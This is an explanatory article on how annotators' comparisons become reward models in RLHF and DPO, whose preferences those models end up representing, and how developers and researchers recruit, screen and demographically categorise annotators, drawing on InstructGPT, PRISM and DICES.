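# Annotator demographics and whose preferences reward models learn

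## From human comparisons to a reward model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get part of their behaviour from the judgments of paid people, called *annotators*. A developer shows an annotator two or more answers to the same request and asks which is better. Each judgment that one answer is better than another is a *comparison*. The developer uses many thousands of comparisons to build a *reward model*, a second program that scores any answer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Annotators differ in age, gender, ethnicity, country and much else, so researchers ask whose preferences the scores represent, and whether it would help to recruit or count annotators by *demographic category*, a label such as "woman", "aged 18 to 30" or "Asian".

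### What an annotator's choice records

Well before any annotator sees an answer, the model is pre-trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a document generator. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), such a model is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about Germany and Italy. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. The first round usually trains the model to imitate good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text.

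*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) means collecting human comparisons, fitting a reward model to them and training the language model against that reward model. Most later recipes derive from OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts (user requests) for the initial imitation round, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for the final round.

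In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A blunt answer tells them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warm answer opens with sympathy, suggests one quick run-through and a point or two for the audience to remember, and says it is fine to rest. Both give much the same advice. Suppose an annotator picks the warm one.

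Each entry in the dataset usually contains only the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some developers also ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having each annotator rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, all from the same person.

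A comparison is also relative, so an annotator may prefer a wrong answer because the other one seemed worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that annotators judge under instructions, time pressure and the assumptions of their own culture, that they may reward a confident tone in a false answer, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

### From choices to a score

To make a reward model, a developer takes a language model and replaces the last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that puts out a single number. That number, $r(x,y)$, is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the rewards to the annotators' choices:

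$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If the warm answer scores 1 point more than the blunt one, the probability that the annotator prefers the warm answer is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 points raises it to about 88%.

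A reward model's predicted choices depend only on the difference between two answers' scores. Scores of 3 and 2 imply exactly the same choices as scores of −7 and −8, so a reward has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers their annotators had written averaged zero.

The developer fits the model by finding rewards that make the recorded choices likely. Each comparison has a loss of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, where the gap is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, and training lowers the average loss. Suppose the warm answer's reward is currently 1 higher than the blunt answer's. An annotator who picks the warm answer adds a loss of 0.31 and a gradient of size 0.27 that widens this difference. An annotator who picks the blunt answer adds a loss of 1.31 and a gradient of size 0.73 that narrows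 it. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the warm answer, the gradients roughly cancel (73 × 0.27 is about 27 × 0.73) and the difference stays near 1. In practice, developers train a reward model on comparisons from tens of thousands of prompts, then use it to score answers that no annotator has read.

### No index for the person

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends on a prompt and an answer. Nothing in it depends on who was judging.

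If each person judges a pair of answers once, two different sets of 100 annotators can produce about the same data and so the same gap of 1. In the first set, each person would choose the warm answer over the blunt one 73% of the time. In the second, 73 people always choose the warm answer and 27 always choose the blunt one. The Bradley–Terry model fits the data from both sets but describes only the first, because it assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that choices are, in Lambert's words, "a noisy reflection" of it. Under that assumption, the choices of the 27 people who wanted a blunt answer are errors around a preference that everyone shares.

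The people who teach this method know about the assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as "no annotator effects" and acknowledges that real data often violate it and the other assumptions listed with it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), labels reflect not only the quality of the answers but also factors such as ambiguity, fatigue, the wording of the task, expertise, and disagreement about values, and the dataset does not distinguish a tired annotator from one with different values.

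More pairwise comparisons may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theoretical result by Qin and colleagues that when annotators differ and the data contain only choices between pairs of answers, no finite dataset can recover how preferences are distributed among them. Recovering this distribution requires rankings of three or more answers. Ouyang and colleagues had such rankings, but their loss function breaks each one into pairs.

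Ouyang and colleagues' figures give some idea of how much disagreement is reduced to a single score. The roughly 40 annotators who supplied the training data had passed the same screening test and read the same instructions. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for so complex a task. The researchers also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the annotators they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The models therefore predicted the choices of other annotators on the same project fairly well, but this is weak evidence about anyone else. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns the language model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

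A reward model of this ordinary kind, fitted to everyone's comparisons together with no record of who made which, is a *pooled reward model*.

### From the score to the language model

Annotators take no part in the last stage of RLHF. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process repeats with other prompts. At this stage, the annotators' preferences affect the language model only through the reward model's scores.

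The score is a stand-in for human preference, and a model that chases it too hard can end up with answers that score well and please nobody. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, treated as a set of probabilities over answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are, and the number $\beta$ sets the price of distance. Lambert derives the exact solution: the best model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that everything adds up to one.

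Suppose that in the presentation example the starting model was equally likely to write either answer, and consider only those two. Under that solution with $\beta = 1$, a reward gap of 1 makes the warm answer $e$ times as likely as the blunt one, or 73% against 27%, the same split as among the annotators. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is $e^{10}$, about 22,000 to 1. The model then almost always writes the warm answer, although only about three in four annotators preferred it. An actual training run may not reach this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction, and engineers choose the penalty's strength.

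*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, dates from 2023 and gets to the same place without a separate reward model. It turns Lambert's solution around. If the best model follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best model, and the gap between two answers can be written entirely in terms of how much more or less likely each has become since the start:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

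The developer puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The loss falls as the warm answer gains probability relative to the blunt one. DPO is simpler and takes less compute than reinforcement learning, though Lambert judges its results slightly worse. He also points out that it still fits an implicit reward model. DPO uses the same three data items and the same formula, so it has no index for the person either.

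### Human comparisons in late 2026

In 2022 human judgment was the only workable source of this signal, but developers now have others. In mathematics and much programming, a program can check the answer, so reinforcement learning with these verifiable rewards needs no annotator. For other tasks, a second language model can compare the responses, a method called AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. The AI judge often works from a written standard. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has a constitution of principles for its models, and other developers generate a checklist, or rubric, for each prompt.

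The leading companies confirm that they still use human comparisons, but how much is hard to say because they do not publish it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes hiring workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), filed under European rules, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and adds that chats may enter training when users send feedback, for instance with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) mentions only in general terms data that users, human trainers and researchers provide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, concludes that human feedback "continues to play a central role" alongside synthetic data. This fits Lambert's account that open projects mostly use AI judgments, while the big laboratories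 treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

Human comparisons matter most where nobody can write a program to check the answer. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) note that many realistic language tasks have no reliable automatic test. According to Lambert, preference training shapes tone, warmth, format, and the balance between being helpful and being harmless. No program can verify that a panicking user should get sympathy before advice. DeepSeek R1, which made verifiable rewards famous, still combined them with general preference reward models in its final round of training.

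Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments have little noise but more bias. Some of the noise in human data comes from people wanting different things, which matters when asking whose preferences count. An AI judge that returns the same verdict every time removes that variation along with the errors.

### Where a demographic category can enter

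The standard procedure does not use an annotator's age, gender or country. A developer who wants to take these into account can do so at three points: when recruiting annotators, when recording the data, and when aggregating many people's judgments into one reward.

The developer can set quotas when recruiting annotators, such as requiring that half be women or that a fixed share come from each of several countries. The pooled reward model then learns from a different mix of choices, but it still has no information about who made them.

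The developer can add a label, such as the annotator's age band, to the three-item record of each comparison, then fit separate scores for different groups or check how well a single score predicts each group's choices. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to represent differing preferences, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) consider such labels most defensible for defining and auditing a population. They caution against reading a label as a group's settled viewpoint, because people within a group can differ substantially.

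When aggregating comparisons, the developer can give each group a weight. If people over 60 make up 10% of the annotators and 20% of the intended users, each of their comparisons can count about twice. Wu and Bodhwani write a population's judgment as a weighted sum of its groups' judgments, and note that the sum is valid only when the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone. Age bands meet that condition, but "women" and "people over 60" do not. Unlike a quota, weighting also requires labels in the training data that show which group each comparison came from.

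## Who developers hire and how they screen them

Developers first affect whose preferences a reward model will learn when they recruit annotators. The best public account of this recruitment is still the one OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022. Companies have published less since, so much of what outsiders know about annotators at the leading laboratories comes from one team of about 40 people.

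### The InstructGPT contractors

OpenAI found its annotators on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and through Scale AI, a company that supplies data work. Ouyang and colleagues wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful answers. They write that for legal reasons they could not hire contractors on demographic criteria. Instead, they tested applicants in four ways:

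- Applicants flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and answers, some of it toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. The researchers had flagged the same material themselves and measured how often the two matched.
- Applicants ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Applicants wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
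- Applicants named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The last question partly made up for the demographic criteria that OpenAI could not use. The researchers applied rough cutoffs of 75% for both kinds of agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then used their judgment to make the final choice from anonymised results. They kept the team small so they could stay in close contact with the annotators, and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

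Ouyang and colleagues also sent the annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people replied. Fourteen were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 17 had a university degree. Half were men, 44.4% were women and 5.6% chose "nonbinary / other". Respondents could choose more than one ethnicity, and 52.6% chose Southeast Asian, 31.6% white, 15.8% Latinx, 10.5% Black and 5.3% East Asian. Twenty-two percent were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American, and seven other countries had one person each. The survey had no South Asian option, which probably explains why many more people chose "Southeast Asian" than were Filipino.

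Nineteen replies are weak evidence about the whole team. If all of them came from the 40 or so annotators who supplied the training data, the share under 35 could be anywhere from 35% to 88%, depending on the ages of the 21 or so who did not answer. The survey also had no questions about politics, religion or income.

### What a test of agreement selects

A 75% cutoff removes careless applicants, but it can also remove careful ones who disagree with the researchers. In a hypothetical test of 100 comparisons, 60 have one plainly better answer, which every attentive applicant picks. The other 40 are choices between a warm and a blunt answer, like the one about the nervous presenter, and the researchers have always marked the warm answer as correct. An applicant who likes warm answers scores 100%, while an equally careful applicant who likes blunt ones scores 60% and does not get the job.

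This selection takes place inside every demographic category. Suppose a share $s$ of the applicants in some category prefer warm answers, and that they pass the test with probability $p_w$, while those who prefer blunt answers pass with probability $p_b$. Among the people who pass, the share who prefer warm answers is

$$s' = \frac{s\,p_w}{s\,p_w + (1-s)\,p_b}$$

Suppose 60% of the women and 50% of the men who apply prefer warm answers, and 80% of applicants who prefer warm answers pass the screening test, while 20% of those who prefer blunt ones do. Among those who pass, 86% of the women and 80% of the men prefer warm answers. If a developer then hires equal numbers of women and men, 83% of the team will prefer warm answers, compared with 55% of the applicants. Recruiting more women or more men would hardly change this. The same holds for a quota sample, in which annotators are recruited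 so that chosen categories appear in fixed proportions, if the recruiter screens it this way.

How strongly this affected InstructGPT is unclear, because Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many applicants failed or how much of the test was a matter of taste. The ranking task probably measured mostly competence. Flagging sensitive content left more room for opinion, because the researchers counted as sensitive anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, and people differ over which political or judgemental remarks do that. The researchers used their own labels as the answer key.

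Nor did the researchers' influence end with hiring, since they also wrote the instructions that the annotators followed.

### The annotators who skipped the test

OpenAI also hired a second set of annotators from the same vendors, but gave them no screening test and kept their judgments out of the training data. These held-out annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the training annotators. This suggests that the test did not make the training annotators unusually like-minded. The held-out annotators also preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the older model it was built from, at about the same rate as the training annotators.

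These results count against the idea that screening produced a team with eccentric tastes, but they are less informative about a milder narrowing of opinion. An agreement rate measures how alike the members of one group are, so two groups can each have a high rate while preferring different answers. The comparison with GPT-3 does bear on whether the two groups agree, but it is an easy test. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and people who disagree about tone or politics could still agree that an answer that follows the instruction is better than one that does not.

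Most of the prompts were also unlikely to reveal differences of opinion. Only 6.9% of those in the reward model's training set involved sensitive content, and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Suppose people divide only on the sensitive prompts, and screening raised the share on one side from 55% to 83%, as in the example above. Two annotators picked at random are on the same side with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, so their agreement on those prompts would rise from 51% to 72%. Across all prompts it would rise by about 1.5 points, no more than the margin of error on the training annotators' figure.

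A bigger limitation is that both groups came from the same vendors. Everyone in them had signed up for paid online work and could do it in English, the language of more than 96% of the data. Comparing the groups can show the effect of OpenAI's own test within that pool, but not how the pool differs from people who never join such a platform. The experiment in which reward models predicted the choices of a left-out group of annotators doesn't show this either, since everyone in it had passed the test. Ouyang and colleagues call their work with the held-out annotators preliminary, and want more research on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree. Their own dataset is poorly suited to finding such prompts because, to save money, they had only one annotator judge most of the comparisons.

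### What other companies have disclosed

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, went through the public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, looking among other things for how each company found, chose and prepared its annotators. (The survey gives 53% as the share of InstructGPT annotators based in Southeast Asia. That figure is for ethnicity, and the annotators' answers did not include where they lived.)

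Anthropic's early approach differed from OpenAI's. For a 2022 project that preceded the first Claude, its researchers hired US workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, choosing from those with the platform's "master" qualification and keeping the most prolific. They later added people from Upwork. They did not filter anyone by agreement, and they mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd.

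Anthropic's team was still fairly uniform. All were in the United States, 68% were white, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic had removed one filter, but its choice of country and platform limited who could take part. Keeping the most prolific workers is also a filter, and workers who make more comparisons have more influence on a pooled reward model.

Meta's approach was closer to OpenAI's. For Llama 2, in 2023, it tested annotators on grammar, reading comprehension and writing, and on how well their judgments matched its quality criteria and its guidelines on sensitive topics. Chalkidis points out that Meta describes these tests in connection with people who wrote example answers, so it is unclear whether the people who compared answers also took them. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons but did not publish the number of annotators or their demographics.

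Google is the only other company in the survey to mention demographics in recruitment. Its report on the first Gemini model states that "for certain data creation and evaluation initiatives" Google considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity. It is unclear whether those initiatives include preference data. Alibaba's report on Qwen 2 mentions annotators who rank answers but does not describe how the company hired them.

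Most of this information dates from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI added nothing about its annotators in its reports on GPT-4 and later models, and Meta added nothing for Llama 3 or 4. Chalkidis considers commercial secrecy a possible reason but gives more weight to three others: company reports now concentrate on benchmarks and new abilities, the methods of collecting human feedback may not have changed much, and developers use more model-generated data. Even if these explanations are right, who the annotators are would still matter for the data they supply. Chalkidis also notes that since 2023 journalists have reported large-scale outsourcing of annotation, mainly to poorer countries, which the companies' documents do not acknowledge.

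### Data labour in the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from a different set of companies and stricter criteria, since only nine indicators stayed the same. But seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse. The project's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

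Twelve of the indicators concern how a company acquires its data, and three of these cover human data work. Those three require a company to name its main sources of new human-generated data, disclose the instructions it gives, and state how it pays workers, where they are and what protections they have. Wan and colleagues publish scores for the twelve together, and the average is 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero, so IBM met all three indicators on human data work and xAI met none. Meta disclosed its instructions for creating data in the 2024 edition but not in 2025.

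A company could get a perfect score on the three indicators while disclosing only one demographic fact about its annotators, their location. None of the indicators covers annotators' age, gender, ethnicity or opinions, or how the company screened them.

Anthropic cites competitive advantage and intellectual property as reasons for withholding information about its data. Google argues that disclosing details of its training data and how it acquired them could help someone plant harmful material there. That is a fair reason to withhold the name of a vendor or a website, but it is much harder to see how an attacker or a competitor could use a table of annotators' age bands.

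### From crowdworkers to experts

The kind of person companies hire also seems to be changing. Wan and colleagues mention the arrival of Turing and Mercor, firms that recruit skilled professionals for AI training, and Meta's large deal with Scale AI in 2025. Experts are better judges of some comparisons, because a layperson choosing between two diagnoses or two proofs may not notice that one is wrong.

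But a doctor has no special authority on whether a panicking user should get sympathy before advice. If the same experts also make that kind of comparison, the reward model learns its tone from a group that is much more educated, and probably richer, than the users. A developer could avoid this by giving factual comparisons to experts and matters of taste to a broader group.

Outsiders can't tell whether the companies do this. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how many people compare answers for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, how old those people are, where they live, what test they had to pass, or what share of the comparisons comes from experts.

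### Reporting in academic research

Academic papers disclose more, though not everything. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 natural language processing papers published at leading venues between 2018 and 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the details, after checking it against 72 tasks they had coded by hand. Its answers matched the final human coding 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other (79.2%).

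| Detail about the annotation | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Guidelines available to readers | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training given to annotators | 18.7% |

Papers also often leave out demographic details. Studies of subjective matters such as hate speech, bias and humour report them somewhat more often, but not consistently. No paper reported the annotators' political orientation for any of the 72 tasks coded by hand. Readers can therefore rarely check whether screening narrowed the range of opinion among annotators.

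Reporting on annotators is weaker when they judge model outputs than when they build datasets, and judging outputs is the task closest to the comparisons used for reward models. Reporting has improved overall since 2018, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump after the field's main conferences introduced a responsible research checklist in 2022, and progress has been slower since. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the search terms favoured papers that feature annotation prominently.

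When a paper omits details about its annotators, the researchers may have trained them carefully without reporting it, or had good reason not to collect personal data. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' age, gender, nationality and political orientation where these are relevant to a subjective task, but they do not want researchers to feel pressured to collect sensitive information when that would be unnecessary or unsafe for the annotators.

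## How annotators are sorted into demographic categories

Before researchers can report how many of their annotators are women, Asian, or over 60, they have to decide what to ask, which answers to offer, which to merge, how many people to recruit from each group, and whose work to discard. The leading AI companies publish almost nothing about these decisions, but two public datasets document them well.

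For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used Prolific, an online platform that finds paid research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023, these annotators talked with language models about topics of their own choosing and scored the answers. Public preference datasets rarely describe their annotators in as much detail as PRISM does, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026).

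### Questions and answer options

PRISM's annotators first filled in a survey about their age, gender, employment, marital status, education, ethnicity, religion, English fluency, country of birth and country of residence. They could decline to answer any question. Most questions had fixed options. The gender options were female, male, non-binary and "prefer to self-describe".

Kirk and colleagues let annotators describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no list of groups would suit people from so many countries. This avoided a problem with OpenAI's InstructGPT survey, which had no South Asian option for its Bangladeshi annotators. But Kirk's annotators wrote 264 different descriptions of their ethnicity and 137 of their religion. Treating each description of ethnicity as a group would leave fewer than six people per group on average, so someone had to merge them.

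### Merging the answers

The researchers had a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, sort the descriptions into broad groups. It made mistakes, such as labelling a person who had written "american" as white. Two of the researchers then checked the labels independently. They agreed on 94% of the ethnicity cases and 96% of the religion cases, and settled the rest by discussion.

When a person's description of their ethnicity was ambiguous, the researchers looked up the simplified ethnicity that the person had given Prolific. If Prolific had none, they recorded "prefer not to say". Some of the 86 people recorded as "prefer not to say" may therefore have answered the ethnicity question.

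Religion raised a different difficulty because people can belong to a religion without believing in it. The researchers generally assigned anyone who mentioned a religion to that religion, so a practising Catholic and an atheist who feels culturally Catholic could both count as Christian. However, studies of trust and altruism suggest that belonging and believing affect behaviour differently.

The sorting produced 969 white annotators, 122 Black or African, 122 Hispanic or Latino, 95 Asian, 68 mixed, 14 Middle Eastern or Arab, 8 Indigenous and 17 "Other". For statistical analysis, Kirk and colleagues merged the Indigenous and Middle Eastern groups into "Other". They kept Hispanic people as a separate group in that analysis but counted them as "Other" when comparing the US sample with the census, because more than 91% of people in the census's own "Other" category are Hispanic. They acknowledge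 that such an "Other" category has "limited or flawed real-world meaning".

They also merged countries of birth into regions, and in most regions one or two countries dominate:

| Region in PRISM | Annotators | Most common countries of birth |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 146 | Mexico (69), Chile (63) |
| Africa | 118 | South Africa (91) |
| Asia | 60 | India, Japan and South Korea (9 each) |
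| Middle East | 50 | Israel (47) |
| Northern America outside the US | 50 | Canada (50) |

PRISM's results for "the Middle East" come almost entirely from Israelis. The dataset includes 64 people born in New Zealand, but only nine born in India and four in China.

Other researchers use much broader categories. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) uses a dataset in which 506 Americans rated the politeness of emails. It divides them into men and "non-men", white and "non-white", and college-educated or not. The 135 people in the "non-white" group are counted together, whatever their ethnicity.

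### Quotas and small cells

Kirk and colleagues recruited through 33 studies. For the UK and the US, they used Prolific's ready-made samples, which match a simplified census on age, ethnicity and gender. They opened 300 places in each country, the smallest sample that Prolific guaranteed to be representative. In the other 31 studies, they set the number of places to give world regions similar weight, and they balanced men and women in 25 of those studies. One study covered all of Asia with 18 people.

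Quotas can only draw on people already on the platform. All 6,584 of Prolific's eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa, so a larger African quota would have added only South Africans.

Another limitation of the UK and US samples is that Prolific matches age, ethnicity and gender separately, not in combination. If half the population is female and half is over 45, a sample can meet both quotas without including any women over 45. To prevent this, a recruiter has to set a quota for each combination of categories, which statisticians call a *cell*. The people in a cell form an *intersectional group*, meaning they share two or more demographic categories.

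Cells quickly become small. With 2 genders, 5 age bands and 5 ethnic groups, a sample of 300 people has on average

$$\frac{300}{2 \times 5 \times 5} = 6$$

people per cell. Adding a question about politics with three options cuts this to two. Suppose a cell has six people and three of them prefer a warm answer to a blunt one. The 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who prefer the warm answer runs from 12% to 88%, so the result is nearly useless.

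A sample that mirrors the population includes few people from small minorities. In a sample of 300, a group that makes up 1% of the population gets 3 places. Kirk and colleagues calculated that Black women aged 18 to 24 would get 0.83 of a place, based on census proportions. A random sample of 300 would include none of them about 44% of the time. Getting 100 people from a group that is 1% of the population would take a proportional sample of 10,000, which would cost £99,000 at PRISM's £9.90 per person.

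PRISM's samples ended up larger than planned, with 341 people in the UK and 386 in the US, because cyberattacks interrupted some annotators, who came back after others had filled their places. Kirk and colleagues then tried to match the census more closely, cell by cell. They first excluded people who had withheld demographic details, people without an even mix of conversation types, and non-binary people, for whom the census had no category. That left 283 people in the UK and 297 in the US.

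Kirk and colleagues drew the number of people that the census implied for each demographic cell, or everyone available if the cell was short. They had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The final samples had 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, and matched the census to within about 7 percentage points. The UK sample still had too few people over 65, and the US sample had too many white people. Kirk and colleagues point out that matching the census more closely made the samples smaller, and a smaller sample is less likely to resemble the population in ways that nobody measured.

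### Equal groups in DICES-350

Researchers who want to compare groups, and do not need to mirror a population, can recruit the same number of people from each. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, did this for DICES-350, in which every annotator lived in the United States and judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers crossed three age groups (Gen Z, Millennial, and Gen X or older) with four ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine and white) and aimed to recruit 10 people for each of the 12 combinations, or 120 in total.

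The researchers recruited 123 people and later removed 19 for poor work, leaving 104. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, give the resulting group sizes:

| | Gen Z | Millennial | Gen X or older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 4 | 12 | 5 | 21 |
| Black | 13 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| Latine | 6 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| White | 5 | 2 | 18 | 25 |
| Multiracial | 6 | 2 | 5 | 13 |

The ethnic groups in the original design are close to equal in size, but the cells are not. One reason may be that annotators reported their demographics only after finishing the work. Of the 123 recruits, 16 ended up in a multiracial group that the design had not included.

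The age columns may also contain an error. Aroyo and colleagues count 49 Gen Z annotators and 27 in Gen X or older among the same 104 people, while the table lists 34 and 42. They report only 31 people in Gen X or older before the removals, so the two papers cannot both be right. Prabhakaran and colleagues later measured agreement within groups but considered some of the age-by-ethnicity cells too small to test.

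The removals also changed the demographic mix. Of the 123 recruits, the researchers removed 14 of the 61 men and 5 of the 62 women. They removed no Latine annotators and three to six from each of the other ethnic groups. More men may have rushed through the work, but the removal criteria are worth examining.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers flagged annotators who often gave the same response, took an unusually short or long time, or disagreed with other annotators unusually often. The researchers then checked the flagged annotators' responses by hand before removing anyone.

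Like OpenAI's screening test, flagging people for disagreement can remove careful annotators, in this case those with a minority view. Suppose 100 careful annotators judge a conversation, and 90 call it safe while 10, from a group it insults, call it unsafe. Each of the 10 disagrees with 91% of the other annotators, compared with 10% for each of the 90. If this happens in many conversations, the 10 will look unreliable. Checking by hand reduces the risk, but Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from error.

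### What surveys seldom record

Many researchers never ask annotators about characteristics that could affect preferences as much as age or gender do. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) examined 135 datasets of hate speech and similar abuse, a subject on which annotators' backgrounds plainly matter. Seventy-eight had no demographic information about annotators. Thirty-three reported age, 33 reported gender, 10 reported some indication of class, such as occupation or income, and three reported political leanings. Thirty-two reported annotators' language, which dataset creators had an obvious reason to ask about because the datasets cover 36 languages. The characteristics that Wang and colleagues list do not include disability or religion.

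Even datasets that researchers choose for their demographic detail leave out some categories. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) uses five such datasets. Two record political identity, two record religion or its importance to the annotator, one records income, and none records disability or first language.

PRISM's survey covered religion and fluency in English, but not politics, income, disability or which language people grew up speaking. Nobody can set a quota for a characteristic the survey left out, or check afterwards whether the sample was skewed on it. A sample can also match the census on age, ethnicity and gender and still consist mostly of graduates. In PRISM as a whole, 59% of annotators had at least a bachelor's degree.

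### The case for coarse categories

Broad groups hide differences among their members, but a researcher with a fixed budget may be unable to measure narrower groups reliably. With 135 "non-white" annotators, the margin of error on the share who prefer a warm answer is about 8 percentage points. If the researcher splits them into five equal groups of 27, each group's margin is about 19 points. Aroyo and colleagues kept their categories few for this reason, and also to shorten recruitment and simplify the analysis. The extra precision is useful only if the merged groups have similar preferences, because the average of two groups that lean in opposite directions doesn't describe either one accurately.

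Researchers can also keep small groups separate instead of merging them. Homan and colleagues kept 10 Indigenous annotators as their own group and used a multilevel model, a statistical method that pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group is small. This makes extreme estimates for small groups less likely, but those estimates then depend heavily on other annotators' answers.

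Coarse categories also protect privacy. PRISM's conversations include people's views on abortion and religion and their accounts of disputes at work. Prolific had only 11 eligible workers in Iceland, and PRISM recruited one. With so few candidates, adding an exact age or occupation to the published record could identify the person. Privacy is also why Kirk and colleagues did not balance men and women in some countries with few active workers.

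Researchers can compare their annotators with a census population only if they use categories that the census also uses. The UK census, for example, counts Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people as subgroups of "Asian", so a researcher who records only "Asian" can still compare the total with the population. If annotators describe themselves entirely in their own words, researchers have to group the answers into census categories before making the comparison.

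The best argument for broad labels is that they can reveal exclusion even in a sample too small to measure a group's opinions. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of 40 people would include no one from it only 1.5% of the time. If a developer's team of 40 has no one from that group, something in the recruitment has probably kept them out, but nobody would notice without labels. Kirk and colleagues could discover that they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 only because they had recorded ethnicity, gender and age.

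Researchers can get most of these benefits and lose less detail if they keep the original answers and merge them only for analysis. PRISM includes people's own descriptions of their ethnicity and religion. For DICES, the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, lists a field for annotators' unprocessed answers about race alongside the coded category.

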